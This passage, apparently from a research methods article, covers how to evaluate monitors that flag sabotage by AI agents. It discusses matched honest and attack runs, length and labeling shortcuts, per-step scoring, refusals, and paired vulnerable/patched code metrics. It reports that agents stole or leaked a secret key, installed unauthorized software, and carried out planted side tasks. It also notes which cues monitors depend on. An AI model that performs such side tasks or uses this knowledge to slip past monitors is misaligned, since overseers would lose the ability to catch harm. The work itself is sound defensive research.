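| Characters per tool call | 1,281 | 1,019 | Left in place |
| Shell calls per run | 17.7 | 21.8 | Left in place |
| Text-editor calls per run | 6.4 | 5.1 | Left in place |
| Python calls per run | 0.34 | 0.04 | Left in place |

A program could have identified almost every attack by searching for the label "cmd" on the shell command, even though both labels produce identical output and the difference has nothing to do with harm. A missing submit step was a weaker cue. Flagging every run without one would have caught 22% of the attacks with no false alarms.

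The makers also noticed smaller differences in the wording of commands, but left them in because none was nearly as one-sided. A classifier could still combine many of these weak cues, as the bag-of-words classifier did with code.

The difference in run length was harder to fix because honest runs have fewer tool calls than attack runs but more text, about 31,000 characters per run compared with 27,500. The extra text comes from heavier use of the text editor, which returns around 4,000 characters each time. MonitoringBench had also edited the attack runs after recording them and cut redundant checks. Longer honest runs would have matched the attacks better in tool calls but worse in characters, so MonitoringBenchHonest left run length unchanged. An evaluator could instead select pairs that are close on both measures, but the set would be smaller.

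### Length in other agent records

Debsarkar and Nahata measured how well length identifies an attack, which average lengths don't show. They used records from five settings of ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's software for control experiments. The same three models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, wrote the honest and attack records in all five. Within each main task, Debsarkar and Nahata ranked the records by number of characters alone.

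Record length separated the two classes in four of the five settings, with an AUROC of up to 0.802. In the fifth, a set of shell tasks, the AUROC was 0.504, no better than chance. Debsarkar and Nahata counted a separation in either direction because attack records are not always longer, so a monitor that flagged long records might not reach 0.802. They worked from one user's repackaged copies of the ControlArena data, which may differ from the original releases.

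Matching the author was therefore not enough to remove the length cue. An edited pair would largely remove it because both versions have nearly the same number of steps.

### Replacing honest runs that look suspicious

An agent without harmful instructions can still do something harmful. For MonitoringBenchHonest, GPT-5.6 Sol therefore graded every honest run, with descriptions of all four of the benchmark's side tasks in its prompt. Any run that scored 7 or more was replaced with a new one that passed the same screening.

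This removed 12 of the 550 runs. In nine of them, the agent had read a secret database key and used it in ways the task didn't require, for example by building it into its solution or adding a feature that transmitted it. In the other three, it had installed software from unauthorized addresses. A monitor would arguably be right to flag these runs.

The makers then tested six monitors on the final set.

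| Monitor | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B caught almost the same share of attacks, but Qwen3.8 27B raised more than eight times as many false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna caught the most attacks and flagged nearly a third of the honest runs.

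Screening can lower these false-positive rates without any change to the monitors. Kimi K3 flagged 13 honest runs in the final set, a rate of 2.4%. If it would also have flagged the 12 discarded runs, and none of their replacements, its rate without screening would have been about 4.6%. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate would have been 33.7% instead of 31.5%. Screening can therefore have the largest relative effect on monitors with the fewest false alarms.

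The discarded runs were those another monitor had flagged as suspicious, and monitors often flag the same runs. The published rates therefore apply to honest runs that a strong model had already cleared. In real use, nobody removes the suspicious runs first, so a reviewer has to deal with them. It would be more informative to keep the 12 runs as a separate group and report the rates with and without them.

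Hollinsworth and colleagues made the opposite choice with their own BashArena runs, keeping honest runs in the honest class even when their judge found side-task work in them. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, labeled each step as side-task work, harmless or undecidable. It found at least one side-task step in 7.2% of Kimi K3's honest runs and 23.8% of those by Qwen3.5-397B, another open model.

Almost all the labels concerned firewall changes. The judge's rules treated deleting any blocking rule as sabotage, even if the block had been planted as part of the task. Screening the honest runs with these labels would have removed nearly a quarter of Qwen3.5-397B's. It would also have removed the cases that best test whether a monitor can tell a legitimate firewall change from a harmful one.

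### Scoring a whole run or each step

A monitor can give a finished run one score, or it can score each step as it happens. Scoring each step may allow someone to stop the harm, but each score can only reflect the steps so far. Evaluators usually use the highest step score as the score for the whole run, so a single step above the threshold flags the run.

Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov compared the two methods using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The step-by-step monitor scored each action before it took effect and had to flag an attack no later than the action that completed the side task.

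| Measure | Whole run | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| Catch rate at 1% false positives | 85% | 49% |
| Catch rate at 3% false positives | 97% | 71% |
| Catch rate at 5% false positives | 97% | 88% |
| Mean score of honest runs | 4.6 | 15.6 (highest step) |

The AUROCs are almost the same, but the catch rates at low false-positive rates differ widely. The catch rates at 1% false positives are the least certain, because 1% of 318 honest runs is only about three runs. The 49% catch rate has a 95% interval of 19% to 72%.

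Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov attribute most of the gap to the early steps of honest runs, when the monitor has little context and sometimes gives a harmless action a high score. Honest steps scored 8.2 on average, but the highest-scoring step in each honest run averaged 15.6. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those runs also misses some attacks.

Long runs make the problem worse, because another step can raise the highest score but never lower it. If each step of an honest run had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag 10% of 10-step runs, 22% of 25-step runs and 53% of 75-step runs. In practice the false-positive rate rises more slowly because the scores within a run are related, especially if the monitor rates how suspicious the whole run looks so far, as this one did.

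Scoring each run by its highest-scoring step can introduce a length cue even if the monitor ignores length, because a run with more steps has more chances of a high score. This favors the monitor when attack runs are longer. *Control OSWorld* can give honest runs more chances instead, since it counts every step of an honest run but only the steps of an attack run up to the harm. This cutoff is realistic because a later flag comes too late to prevent the harm. To find out whether the monitor recognizes the harm, an evaluator could also cut each honest run to the number of steps counted in its attack partner and compare the highest scores again.

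Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the highest-step rule by treating each step as a separate item. They counted every step from the first harmful one onward as harmful, and all earlier steps and all steps in honest runs as clean. This gives long attacks more weight. On BashArena, 2,256 of Qwen3.5-397B's attack runs contributed 86,290 harmful steps, or about 38 each. Steps from one run are not independent, so the researchers resampled whole runs to calculate margins of error.

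Labels for individual steps are also less certain than the label for a run. The judge read each step alone, and it repeated 95% to 97% of its labels when given the same request again. When it was also given the whole preceding record and the agent's private reasoning, it kept 83% of its labels on a representative SHADE-Arena sample and 52% on a set of difficult cases. Most of the changes involved steps it had first called undecidable.

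### Attacks that fail or never start

An agent with a harmful instruction may ignore it, attempt it and fail, or complete it. If the agent ignores the instruction, the run contains no harm for a monitor to find, so it shouldn't count as a missed attack. Both studies exclude these runs, but they treat failed attempts differently.

Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov count an attack only if a program confirms that the agent completed the side task. This gives a clear label, but the number of attacks depends on the agent's ability. Opus 4.8 completed 287 of 318 side tasks and GPT-5.2 only 69. As with the backdoored programs, the catch rate for GPT-5.2 covers only the side tasks it completed.

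Hollinsworth and colleagues count a run as an attack from the first step the judge marks, even if the attack fails. Qwen3.5-397B started the side task in 349 of 350 attack runs and completed it in 289, so their rule keeps many failed attempts. A monitor should arguably catch those too, since an attempt to steal data is harmful even if the upload fails.

This rule can also exclude successful attacks. In a scenario about dividing money among charities, Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 attack runs, but the judge marked a harmful step in only four of them. The others were left out of the results because no single step was clearly part of the side task. These may well be the attacks that a monitor is most likely to miss. If so, excluding them makes the catch rate look better than it is.

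An evaluator can avoid this by checking both the attempt and the outcome and keeping a run if either shows harm. Reporting catch rates separately for completed and failed attacks would then show how much the choice matters.

### When the monitor doesn't answer

Some monitors return no score because the model refuses or the company serving it blocks the request. In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no score for 3,434 of the 21,720 steps in Qwen3.5-397B's SHADE-Arena runs. Anthropic's safety filter blocked these requests, mostly citing its policy on cyber content. The refusals affected about half of the harmful steps and 5% of the clean ones, so the result depends heavily on how refusals are counted.

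| Treatment of a refusal | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Counts as not flagged | AUROC at or below chance |
| Left out | Fewer than half of the harmful steps remain |
| Counts as the highest suspicion score | 63% caught at a 5% false-positive rate, none at 1% or 2% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues gave refusals and blocks the highest suspicion score. Refusals alone give 4.8% of the clean steps that score, so any threshold that catches a harmful step also flags those clean steps. The monitor therefore catches nothing at a 1% false-positive rate.

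Counting refusals as flags is reasonable if a person would review every step the monitor refused to judge. But part of the catch rate then comes from the safety filter, which may be reacting to the subject instead of the harm. Matched pairs can help distinguish these reactions. If the filter blocks both versions of a security task, the pair is scored as "both flagged" and doesn't count as a success for the monitor.

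The rate of refusals and blocks also varies with the tasks. The provider of GPT-6.1 Sol blocked 16 of the 21,720 SHADE-Arena steps, but on BashArena the monitor refused or its provider blocked 16% of the steps it was asked to score for the same agent. Evaluators should therefore report refusals and blocks separately for the planted and clean versions of each set of tasks.

Other missing scores can affect the two classes unequally. When the open model Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored its own SHADE-Arena runs, 228 steps were too long for it to read, and all came from honest runs. Leaving these steps out removes part of the longest honest runs, where a false alarm on at least one step is most likely. An evaluator can calculate the false-positive rate twice, once counting every missing step as flagged and once counting every one as cleared, and report the range.

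## Scoring the pairs

The same verdicts can score well or poorly depending on the metric. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran GPT-5.2 on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The model's F1, a common measure for vulnerability detectors, was 0.672, while its pair-correct rate was 0.111.

### What a random monitor would score

If the vulnerable function counts as the planted version, GPT-5.2 classified 11.1% of pairs correctly, flagged both functions in 81.9%, cleared both in 5.1%, and reversed the two in 1.9%. To judge these results, an evaluator needs to know what a monitor would score without reading the code.

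Suppose a monitor flags each item at random with probability p. It gets a pair right, by flagging the planted version and clearing the clean one, with probability p(1 − p). It is equally likely to reverse the pair by clearing the planted version and flagging the clean one. It flags both versions with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)².

The pair-correct rate of this monitor is highest at p = 0.5, where each verdict is a coin toss and the rate is 0.25. That is higher than the rate for 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. The coin toss reaches this rate because it flags half of the items. A random monitor that flags 90% of them gets only 9% of the pairs right.

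The net score removes this effect by subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs. For a random monitor the two shares are equal, so its expected net score is zero for every p.

| Outcome | Coin (p = 0.5) | Random monitor (p = 0.884) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.111 |
| Both flagged | 0.250 | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| Both cleared | 0.250 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
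| Reversed | 0.250 | 0.103 | 0.019 |
| Net score | 0 | 0 | 0.092 |

GPT-5.2 flagged 88.4% of the functions, so a fair baseline is a random monitor that flags equally often. GPT-5.2 got only slightly more pairs right than that monitor would, but it reversed far fewer, meaning that it rarely flagged the harmless version and passed the harmful one. Its verdicts on the two versions differed in 130 pairs, and in 111 of those it flagged the harmful version.

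Counting reversals can also change which monitor looks better. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.7% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen3-8B reversed 11.2% of the pairs and Opus 4.8 reversed 1.9%, so Opus 4.8 has the higher net score, 0.158 to 0.095.

The net score corrects for random flagging but not for shortcuts. The line-counting monitor can't detect harm, yet its net score is slightly positive, and a stronger shortcut would have made the score much higher.

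### What the joint outcomes add

The catch rate and the false-positive rate are both sums of two outcomes:

catch rate = correct + both flagged

false-positive rate = reversed + both flagged

The catch rate minus the false-positive rate equals the net score, correct − reversed, because "both flagged" appears in both rates and cancels. For GPT-5.2, the catch rate is 0.111 + 0.819 = 0.930, the false-positive rate is 0.019 + 0.819 = 0.838, and the difference is 0.092. Medical researchers use the same difference to rate diagnostic tests and call it Youden's J.

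An evaluator can therefore calculate the net score without knowing which clean version belongs to which planted one. The four joint outcomes contain more information. Three invented monitors all have a catch rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%:

| Monitor | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Y | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 20% |
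| Z | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% |

Monitor X usually gives both versions the same verdict because most edits don't move its score across the threshold, but whenever its verdict changes, the change is in the right direction. Monitor Z changes its verdict on every pair, and in 40% of them the change is in the wrong direction. Its pair-correct rate is three times X's, but its reaction to an edit is much weaker evidence of whether the edit is harmful. Monitor Y's results match what independent verdicts on the two versions would produce, since 60% × 60% = 36%.

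These differences matter to someone trying to find out why a monitor fails, but might not matter to someone choosing a monitor for single programs, because all three monitors would catch the same share of harmful programs and raise the same share of false alarms.

### Why F1 rewards flagging everything

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, another name for the catch rate:

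F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged 930 vulnerable functions and 838 patched ones, so its precision was 930/1,768 = 0.526. Its recall was 0.930 and its F1 was 0.672. A monitor that flags every function has almost the same F1, although it gets no pair right. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, because half of the functions are vulnerable, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667.

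On complete pairs, F1 depends only on the net score and the flag rate p, the share of all items that the monitor flags:

F1 = (2p + net score) / (1 + 2p)

A random monitor with GPT-5.2's flag rate of 0.884 would score 1.768/2.768 = 0.639. GPT-5.2's net score adds only 0.033 to that.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's results follow this pattern. They tested seven models on six sets of pairs. Across the 42 combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the pair-correct rate. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, and it got between 8% and 12% of the pairs right on those five sets. No model had both the highest F1 and the highest pair-correct rate on the same set.

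In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look up related vulnerability information and add it to a model's prompt. With one of these systems, GRACE, the open model Llama-3.1-8B called almost every function vulnerable. As a result, it reached an F1 of 0.67 on PrimeVul's pairs but a pair-correct rate of 0.00.

Cichoń and Dmitruk advise against reporting any score for individual functions on its own. That seems too strict for accuracy on complete pairs, which equals 0.5 plus half the net score and so doesn't rise just because a monitor flags more often. GPT-5.2's accuracy would be 0.546, which correctly shows that it is barely better than chance. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other, as in PrimeVul's full test set.

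Ding and colleagues proposed a measure closer to practical use: the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when it may flag at most 0.5% of the safe ones. CodeBERT, an older code model, had an F1 of 0.63 when trained and tested on BigVul, but missed 82% of the vulnerable functions under this limit.

A paired set is usually too small to set a threshold for a low false-alarm rate. PrimeVul's paired set has 564 patched functions, so a 0.5% limit allows only two false alarms. The full test set has 25,216 safe functions, so the same limit allows 126. An evaluator can choose the threshold on a large clean collection like this one and then apply it to the pairs, as long as the clean code in both is similar.

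### Pairs with numerical scores

A suspicion score gives more detail than a verdict. The within-pair difference is the planted version's score minus the clean version's. Within-pair ranking is the share of pairs in which this difference is positive. A pair crosses the threshold if the clean version scores at or below it and the planted version scores above it, which is the same as getting both verdicts right.

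The two scores in a pair can differ widely and still fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 50, a rise from 60 to 95 doesn't change the verdict, but a rise from 49 to 51 does. In the invented example below, every planted version scores higher than its clean version, but only one pair has scores on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Pair | Clean version | Planted version | Difference | Verdicts at a threshold of 50 |
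|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 7 | Both cleared |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 6 | Both cleared |
| 3 | 42 | 55 | 13 | Correct |
| 4 | 63 | 70 | 7 | Both flagged |
| 5 | 84 | 90 | 6 | Both flagged |

The within-pair ranking is 100%, but the pair-correct rate is 20%. Moving the threshold can't raise the pair-correct rate, because the five pairs' ranges from clean to planted score don't overlap, so no threshold can fall inside more than one of them.

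The AUROC is 0.60 because the planted program scores higher in 15 of the 25 combinations. These include all five true pairs but only ten of the 20 combinations of unrelated programs. If the same pattern held for 100 pairs, only 100 of the 10,000 combinations would be true pairs, so the AUROC would fall to 0.505 while within-pair ranking accuracy stayed at 100%.

AUROC and within-pair ranking differ so much here because the programs' scores vary widely even before the harmful edit. Clean programs score from 5 to 84, and the edit adds about 8 points on average, so a score of 70 on an unfamiliar program could come from the harm or from the program itself. A reviewer who also has the code from before the change could score both versions and look at the difference, although a harmless edit might raise the score just as much.

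*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes the same distinction for classifiers that read a language model's activations and score requests as harmful or harmless. It reports AUROC and within-pair ranking separately, and tests whether one threshold works across pairs. It divides the pairs into five groups, chooses a threshold on four of them and applies it unchanged to the fifth. Both members of a pair stay in the same group, so the threshold is never chosen using a near-copy of a test item. It also reports how many harmless items score above the median harmful one. In the five-pair example, two of the five clean programs score above the median harmful program.

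Evaluators need a rule for ties too. If a monitor ranks 60 pairs correctly, ranks 10 incorrectly and gives equal scores in 30, its within-pair ranking is 60% when ties count as failures and 75% when they count as half. *The Entanglement Wall* gives ties half credit but also reports the three counts, so readers can apply either rule.

### How precise a net score is

A net score measured on 1,000 pairs would be slightly different on another 1,000. To estimate by how much, an evaluator can give each correct pair a value of +1, each reversed pair −1 and every other pair 0. The net score is the average of these values. Its standard error, which describes how far such an average typically lies from the true value, is

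√((correct + reversed − net score²) / number of pairs)

For Opus 4.8, the standard error is √((0.177 + 0.019 − 0.158²) / 1,000), or about 0.013. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.158, from 0.132 to 0.184.

Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference in flag rates between vulnerable and patched functions. Some functions look suspicious in both versions, and subtracting one verdict from the other cancels this out. Opus 4.8 flagged 71.0% of the vulnerable functions and 55.2% of the patched ones. If these were two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference would be √((0.710 × 0.290 + 0.552 × 0.448) / 1,000), or about 0.021. Matching the precision of the 1,000 pairs would take about 2,650 unrelated functions of each kind.

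For some other measures, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error too small. Opus 4.8 flagged 63.1% of the functions overall. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives this rate a standard error of 0.011, but the correct figure is 0.014, because the second version of a function adds little new information about how often the model flags code. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

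Bootstrap resampling works in both cases and also for F1 and AUROC, which have no such simple formula. The evaluator draws 1,000 pairs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Each draw must include both versions of a pair.

If several pairs share a base program, the evaluator should draw whole programs with all their pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for questions asked in several wordings, drawing whole questions instead of single wordings. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

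Pairing also helps when comparing two monitors. The evaluator subtracts one monitor's value from the other's on each pair and calculates the interval for the average difference. When Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked their seven models on each of the six sets, this kind of comparison could distinguish neighboring models in only three of 36 cases, so most of the exact ranks mean little.

### Testing the verdicts

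McNemar's test checks whether a monitor gets more pairs right than it reverses by more than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs with two equal verdicts and calculates

(correct − reversed)² / (correct + reversed)

from the numbers of pairs. For GPT-5.2, this is (111 − 19)² / 130, or about 65. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so GPT-5.2's verdicts are clearly not random. That doesn't make it a useful monitor, since it also flagged 83.8% of the patched functions.

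The formula is unreliable when few verdicts differ. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which used the test to compare text classifiers, switched to exact probabilities when fewer than 20 verdicts differed. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found the standard exact version too cautious. They favor the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result.

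The choice between the exact test and its mid-p version can change the conclusion. On the 33 hand-assembled pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, Opus 4.8 got five right and reversed none. If each of the five were equally likely to go either way, all five would be right with probability 1/32. The exact two-sided test doubles this to 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level. The mid-p version gives half that, 0.031, which is significant. Evaluators should therefore choose the version before they see the verdicts, though with only five informative pairs neither result is strong evidence.

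### Repeating noisy judgements

A language model may give a different answer when it reads the same program again. Miller separates this noise from the variation between test items and shows that averaging several readings reduces only the noise. In his example of yes-or-no scores on questions of evenly spread difficulty, two readings per question reduce the variance of the average by a third, and four reduce it by half. More readings can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If the model reads each of 200 pairs three times, they still count as 200 pairs when the evaluator calculates the margin of error.

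Cichoń and Dmitruk read each function three times and used the majority verdict. They estimated that with a single reading, the pair-correct rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.009 to 0.022 on 200 pairs, and 0.004 to 0.011 on 1,000. A gap of 0.03 between two models on 200 pairs could easily be noise.

Kaniewski and colleagues repeated the best configuration of each system three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.01, so they ran the other configurations once. Their result shows that the systems are fairly consistent on those pairs, but it doesn't measure how much the scores would change with different pairs.

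A majority vote also changes the monitor under test. If a monitor flags a program on 80% of readings, the majority of three readings flags it about 90% of the time. If the monitor will read each program once in practice, the evaluator should average the results of single readings instead.

Miller advises against removing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because doing so changes the behavior under test. A monitor that flags a program on 60% of readings might flag it every time at temperature zero. For a monitor that answers without reasoning first, he suggests using the probability it assigns to "yes", which avoids the randomness of sampling an answer.

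### Reading the verdict from the answer

A monitor often writes several paragraphs, from which the tester has to extract a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk told every model to begin its answer with a line stating "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", which a simple program could read. They then gave the same answers to three other language models, which judged what each answer concluded. Replacing the program with a judge changed the pair-correct rate by a median of only 0.001 across 68 models.

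The change was much larger for a few models, ranging from −0.11 to +0.17. A modified version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, and its pair-correct rate was 0.006. The judges agreed with its verdict line only about two-thirds of the time. When they disagreed, the program was scoring a line that contradicted the analysis below it. Using the judges' readings instead raised the rate to between 0.16 and 0.18.

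Judges also make mistakes. One of the three, gpt-oss-120b, tended to label "not vulnerable" answers as "vulnerable", mostly for patched functions, so it counted correct pairs as pairs with both functions flagged. This reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 0.111 to 0.064. In a related check, Grok 4.3 labeled all 86 empty answers it received "not vulnerable".

A model's formatting can also affect its score. Ministral-3-8B put its verdict in bold, and the scoring program missed the verdict on 14.1% of functions because of the extra symbols. With a more tolerant program, the pair-correct rate rose from 0.083 to 0.114.

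A model may also give no verdict because it reaches the limit on answer length. Evaluators set this limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the setting in PrimeVul's released code, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers. The share was 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and zero at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11% of its answers at 4,096 tokens.

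On 90 pairs, raising GPT-5.2's token limit from 1,024 to 32,768 increased its pair-correct rate from 0.067 to 0.089. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to +0.067, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a doubling of the rate. Switching models on the same set of pairs changed the rate by 0.07 to 0.18, and switching sets with the same model changed it by 0.05 to 0.16.

The way an evaluator treats missing verdicts can matter as much as the number missing. One small DeepSeek model gave no usable verdict on at least one function in 20.8% of pairs. Its pair-correct rate was 0.101 over all pairs, but would be 0.128 without those pairs. Kaniewski and colleagues reported a result only if at least 95% of pairs had readable verdicts. One of their systems, VulTriage, met this standard with five of 22 models, so its average covers only the five that followed its format.

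### Giving credit for the right reason

A model may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's explanation with the known flaw. If a model flagged the vulnerable function but named a different problem, they counted the flaw as missed. If it flagged the patched function for an unrelated problem, their lenient method counted the function as correctly cleared. A stricter method told the model to ignore the unrelated problem and try again, up to four times.

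These rules suit a test of whether a model understands a particular flaw. But when a monitor flags clean code, a person spends time checking it, whatever reason the monitor gives. The formula for a random monitor also no longer applies, because a monitor that flags both versions can now get the pair right if it names the flaw only in the version where it was planted. Evaluators should therefore report a score based on reasons alongside the one based on verdicts.

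### Reporting checklist

Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend several of the items below. The rest follow from the calculations above.

- Give the number of pairs and the number of separate programs or projects they come from.
- Report all four outcomes, with missing verdicts as a fifth, and state whether the rates cover all pairs or only the complete ones.
- Give the catch rate, false-positive rate and net score, with a 95% interval based on whole pairs or larger related groups.
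- State the threshold and the data used to choose it.
- For numerical scores, report the typical within-pair difference, the within-pair ranking with the number of ties, and the AUROC.
- Report F1 only next to the four outcomes and the score of a monitor that flags everything.
- Call one monitor better than another only if the interval for their difference on the same pairs excludes zero.
- State the number of readings per item, the temperature and the rule for combining readings.
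- Publish the prompt, the output limit and the rule for extracting verdicts, and say how often a judge disagreed with that rule.

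## Whether verdicts follow the harmful edit

A monitor that detects harm should change its verdict when someone adds or removes the harm, and keep it when someone changes anything else. The evidence is mixed on whether language models do this. Models that read a C function before and after a security fix usually give both versions the same verdict. But a Claude Sonnet 5 monitor that read short Python programs reacted strongly to most backdoors and hardly at all to who had written the honest code.

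### Vulnerable and patched functions

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven provider-hosted models on all six of their sets of pairs. They also tested 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs from the largest set. The table shows the results for the seven provider-hosted models. Its last two columns cover the 1,000 pairs and can be calculated from the four outcomes.

| Model | Pair-correct rate across six sets | Mean net score | Same verdict on both versions | Correct when the verdicts differ |
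|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.09–0.25 | 0.114 | 71% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.114 | 80% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.093 | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13–0.24 | 0.090 | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.056 | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.06–0.12 | 0.050 | 86% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07–0.15 | 0.038 | 86% | 59% |

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score on the 1,000 pairs included zero, the value expected from a monitor that ignores the edit. All 37 are open models. A quarter of the open models flagged both versions in more than 80% of pairs.

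Extra training on security data did not help. The seven models that had it scored between −0.03 and +0.04. Size mattered less than one might expect. The open Qwen3.6-27B had a net score of 0.205, about the same as Grok 4.3's 0.217 on those pairs.

### Does the shared text decide the verdict?

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. Their main evidence is how often the two verdicts agree. At Opus 4.8's flag rates of 71.0% for vulnerable functions and 55.2% for patched ones, independent verdicts would agree in about 52% of pairs, but its verdicts agreed in 80%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement:

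kappa = (0.804 − 0.522) / (1 − 0.522) = 0.59

For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed significantly more often than by chance, with kappas between 0.08 and 0.74. Three of the other four flagged almost every function, so their verdicts varied too little for the test to detect agreement beyond chance.

High agreement within pairs shows that the shared text affects the verdicts, but the edit may also affect them. Gemma 3 12B, the model with the highest kappa, gave different verdicts in only 70 of the 1,000 pairs. It was right in 35 of those and wrong in 35, so there is no sign that its verdicts follow the edit. Opus 4.8 also has a high kappa, but its verdicts differed in 196 pairs and were right in 177 of them.

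The net scores show that many models react to the edit. Of the 68 intervals, 30 lie wholly above zero, including those of all seven models in the table. About two would do so by chance if no model reacted. Some of the other models may react too weakly for this test to detect, because 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.03 for a model whose verdicts differ in a quarter of pairs. The shared text therefore determines most verdicts, and the edit changes a minority of them.

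A model can also be right to flag both versions if the code they share contains another fault. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, found a function from the mruby project that appears twice in PrimeVul's paired test set with identical code. One entry is labeled "safe" because it contains the fix for one vulnerability, while the other is labeled "vulnerable" because it still contains a different one. A model that correctly flags the "safe" entry is therefore marked wrong.

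Wang and Huang found ten cases in the set where similar code had opposite labels for different vulnerabilities. They also examined 97 patched functions flagged by their own detection system and judged that 17 of the flags pointed to a real security concern. Remaining faults like these probably explain some, but not most, of the pairs in which models flag both versions.

Eight open models altered to stop them from refusing requests provide further evidence that a model's readiness to flag code is separate from its ability to tell the paired versions apart. In seven of the eight, the alteration changed the net score by no more than 0.035, but the share of pairs with both versions flagged sometimes changed a lot. For Qwen3-8B, that share fell from 41% to 27%, while the net score went from 0.122 to 0.127. Shahriar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the description that came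 with the code.

### What the activations contain

A model might give both versions the same verdict even though its internal processing differs between them. To look for such a difference, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared four ways of getting a judgement from the same six open models:

- The written verdict is the model's ordinary answer.
- The "yes" probability is how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no" when asked whether the function is vulnerable, without writing an analysis first.
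- An activation oracle is a version of the model with extra training that lets it answer questions about activations. Here it received the activations from the end of each function, cut so that they included the edited part.
- A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. For this one, Cichoń and Dmitruk averaged the activations over the whole function and trained a logistic regression on the labels. They always tested it on software projects that were not in its training data.

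The table gives the within-pair ranking for each method. A written verdict has no score, so a pair with two equal verdicts counts as half right.

| Model | Written verdict | "Yes" probability | Activation oracle | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.516 | 0.551 | 0.505 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.561 | 0.473 | 0.433 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.571 | 0.448 | 0.517 | 0.816 |
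| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.501 | 0.448 | 0.452 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.497 | 0.514 | 0.483 | 0.808 |

For these models, the probability of "yes" was higher for the vulnerable function in only about half of the pairs. This rules out one possible explanation for the written verdicts, that the models score the vulnerable function higher but both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, as in a pair that scores 60 and 95.

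The probes did much better. Even on the 564 pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%, the median probe ranked 78% correctly. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two versions and that the models' answers don't reflect.

However, this doesn't show that a model uses the information. Activations carry many details of the input text, and a probe can learn from labeled examples which details correlate with the label. A probe could probably learn to tell whether a programmer indents with tabs or spaces, which has nothing to do with the verdict. The probes were also about equally accurate for models whose verdicts differed widely. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 95% of all functions and Qwen3-14B flagged 52%, but their probes scored 0.815 and 0.816.

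To test whether a model uses the signal, a researcher would need to shift the activations in the direction the probe had learned while the model judged a function, and see whether the verdict changed. Other researchers have done this for signals related to truthfulness, but Cichoń and Dmitruk did not. They also did not train a probe on the activations of a network with random weights. If that probe performed equally well, the signal would come from the text rather than from anything the model had learned about code.

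### Why the probe fails when a fix removes code

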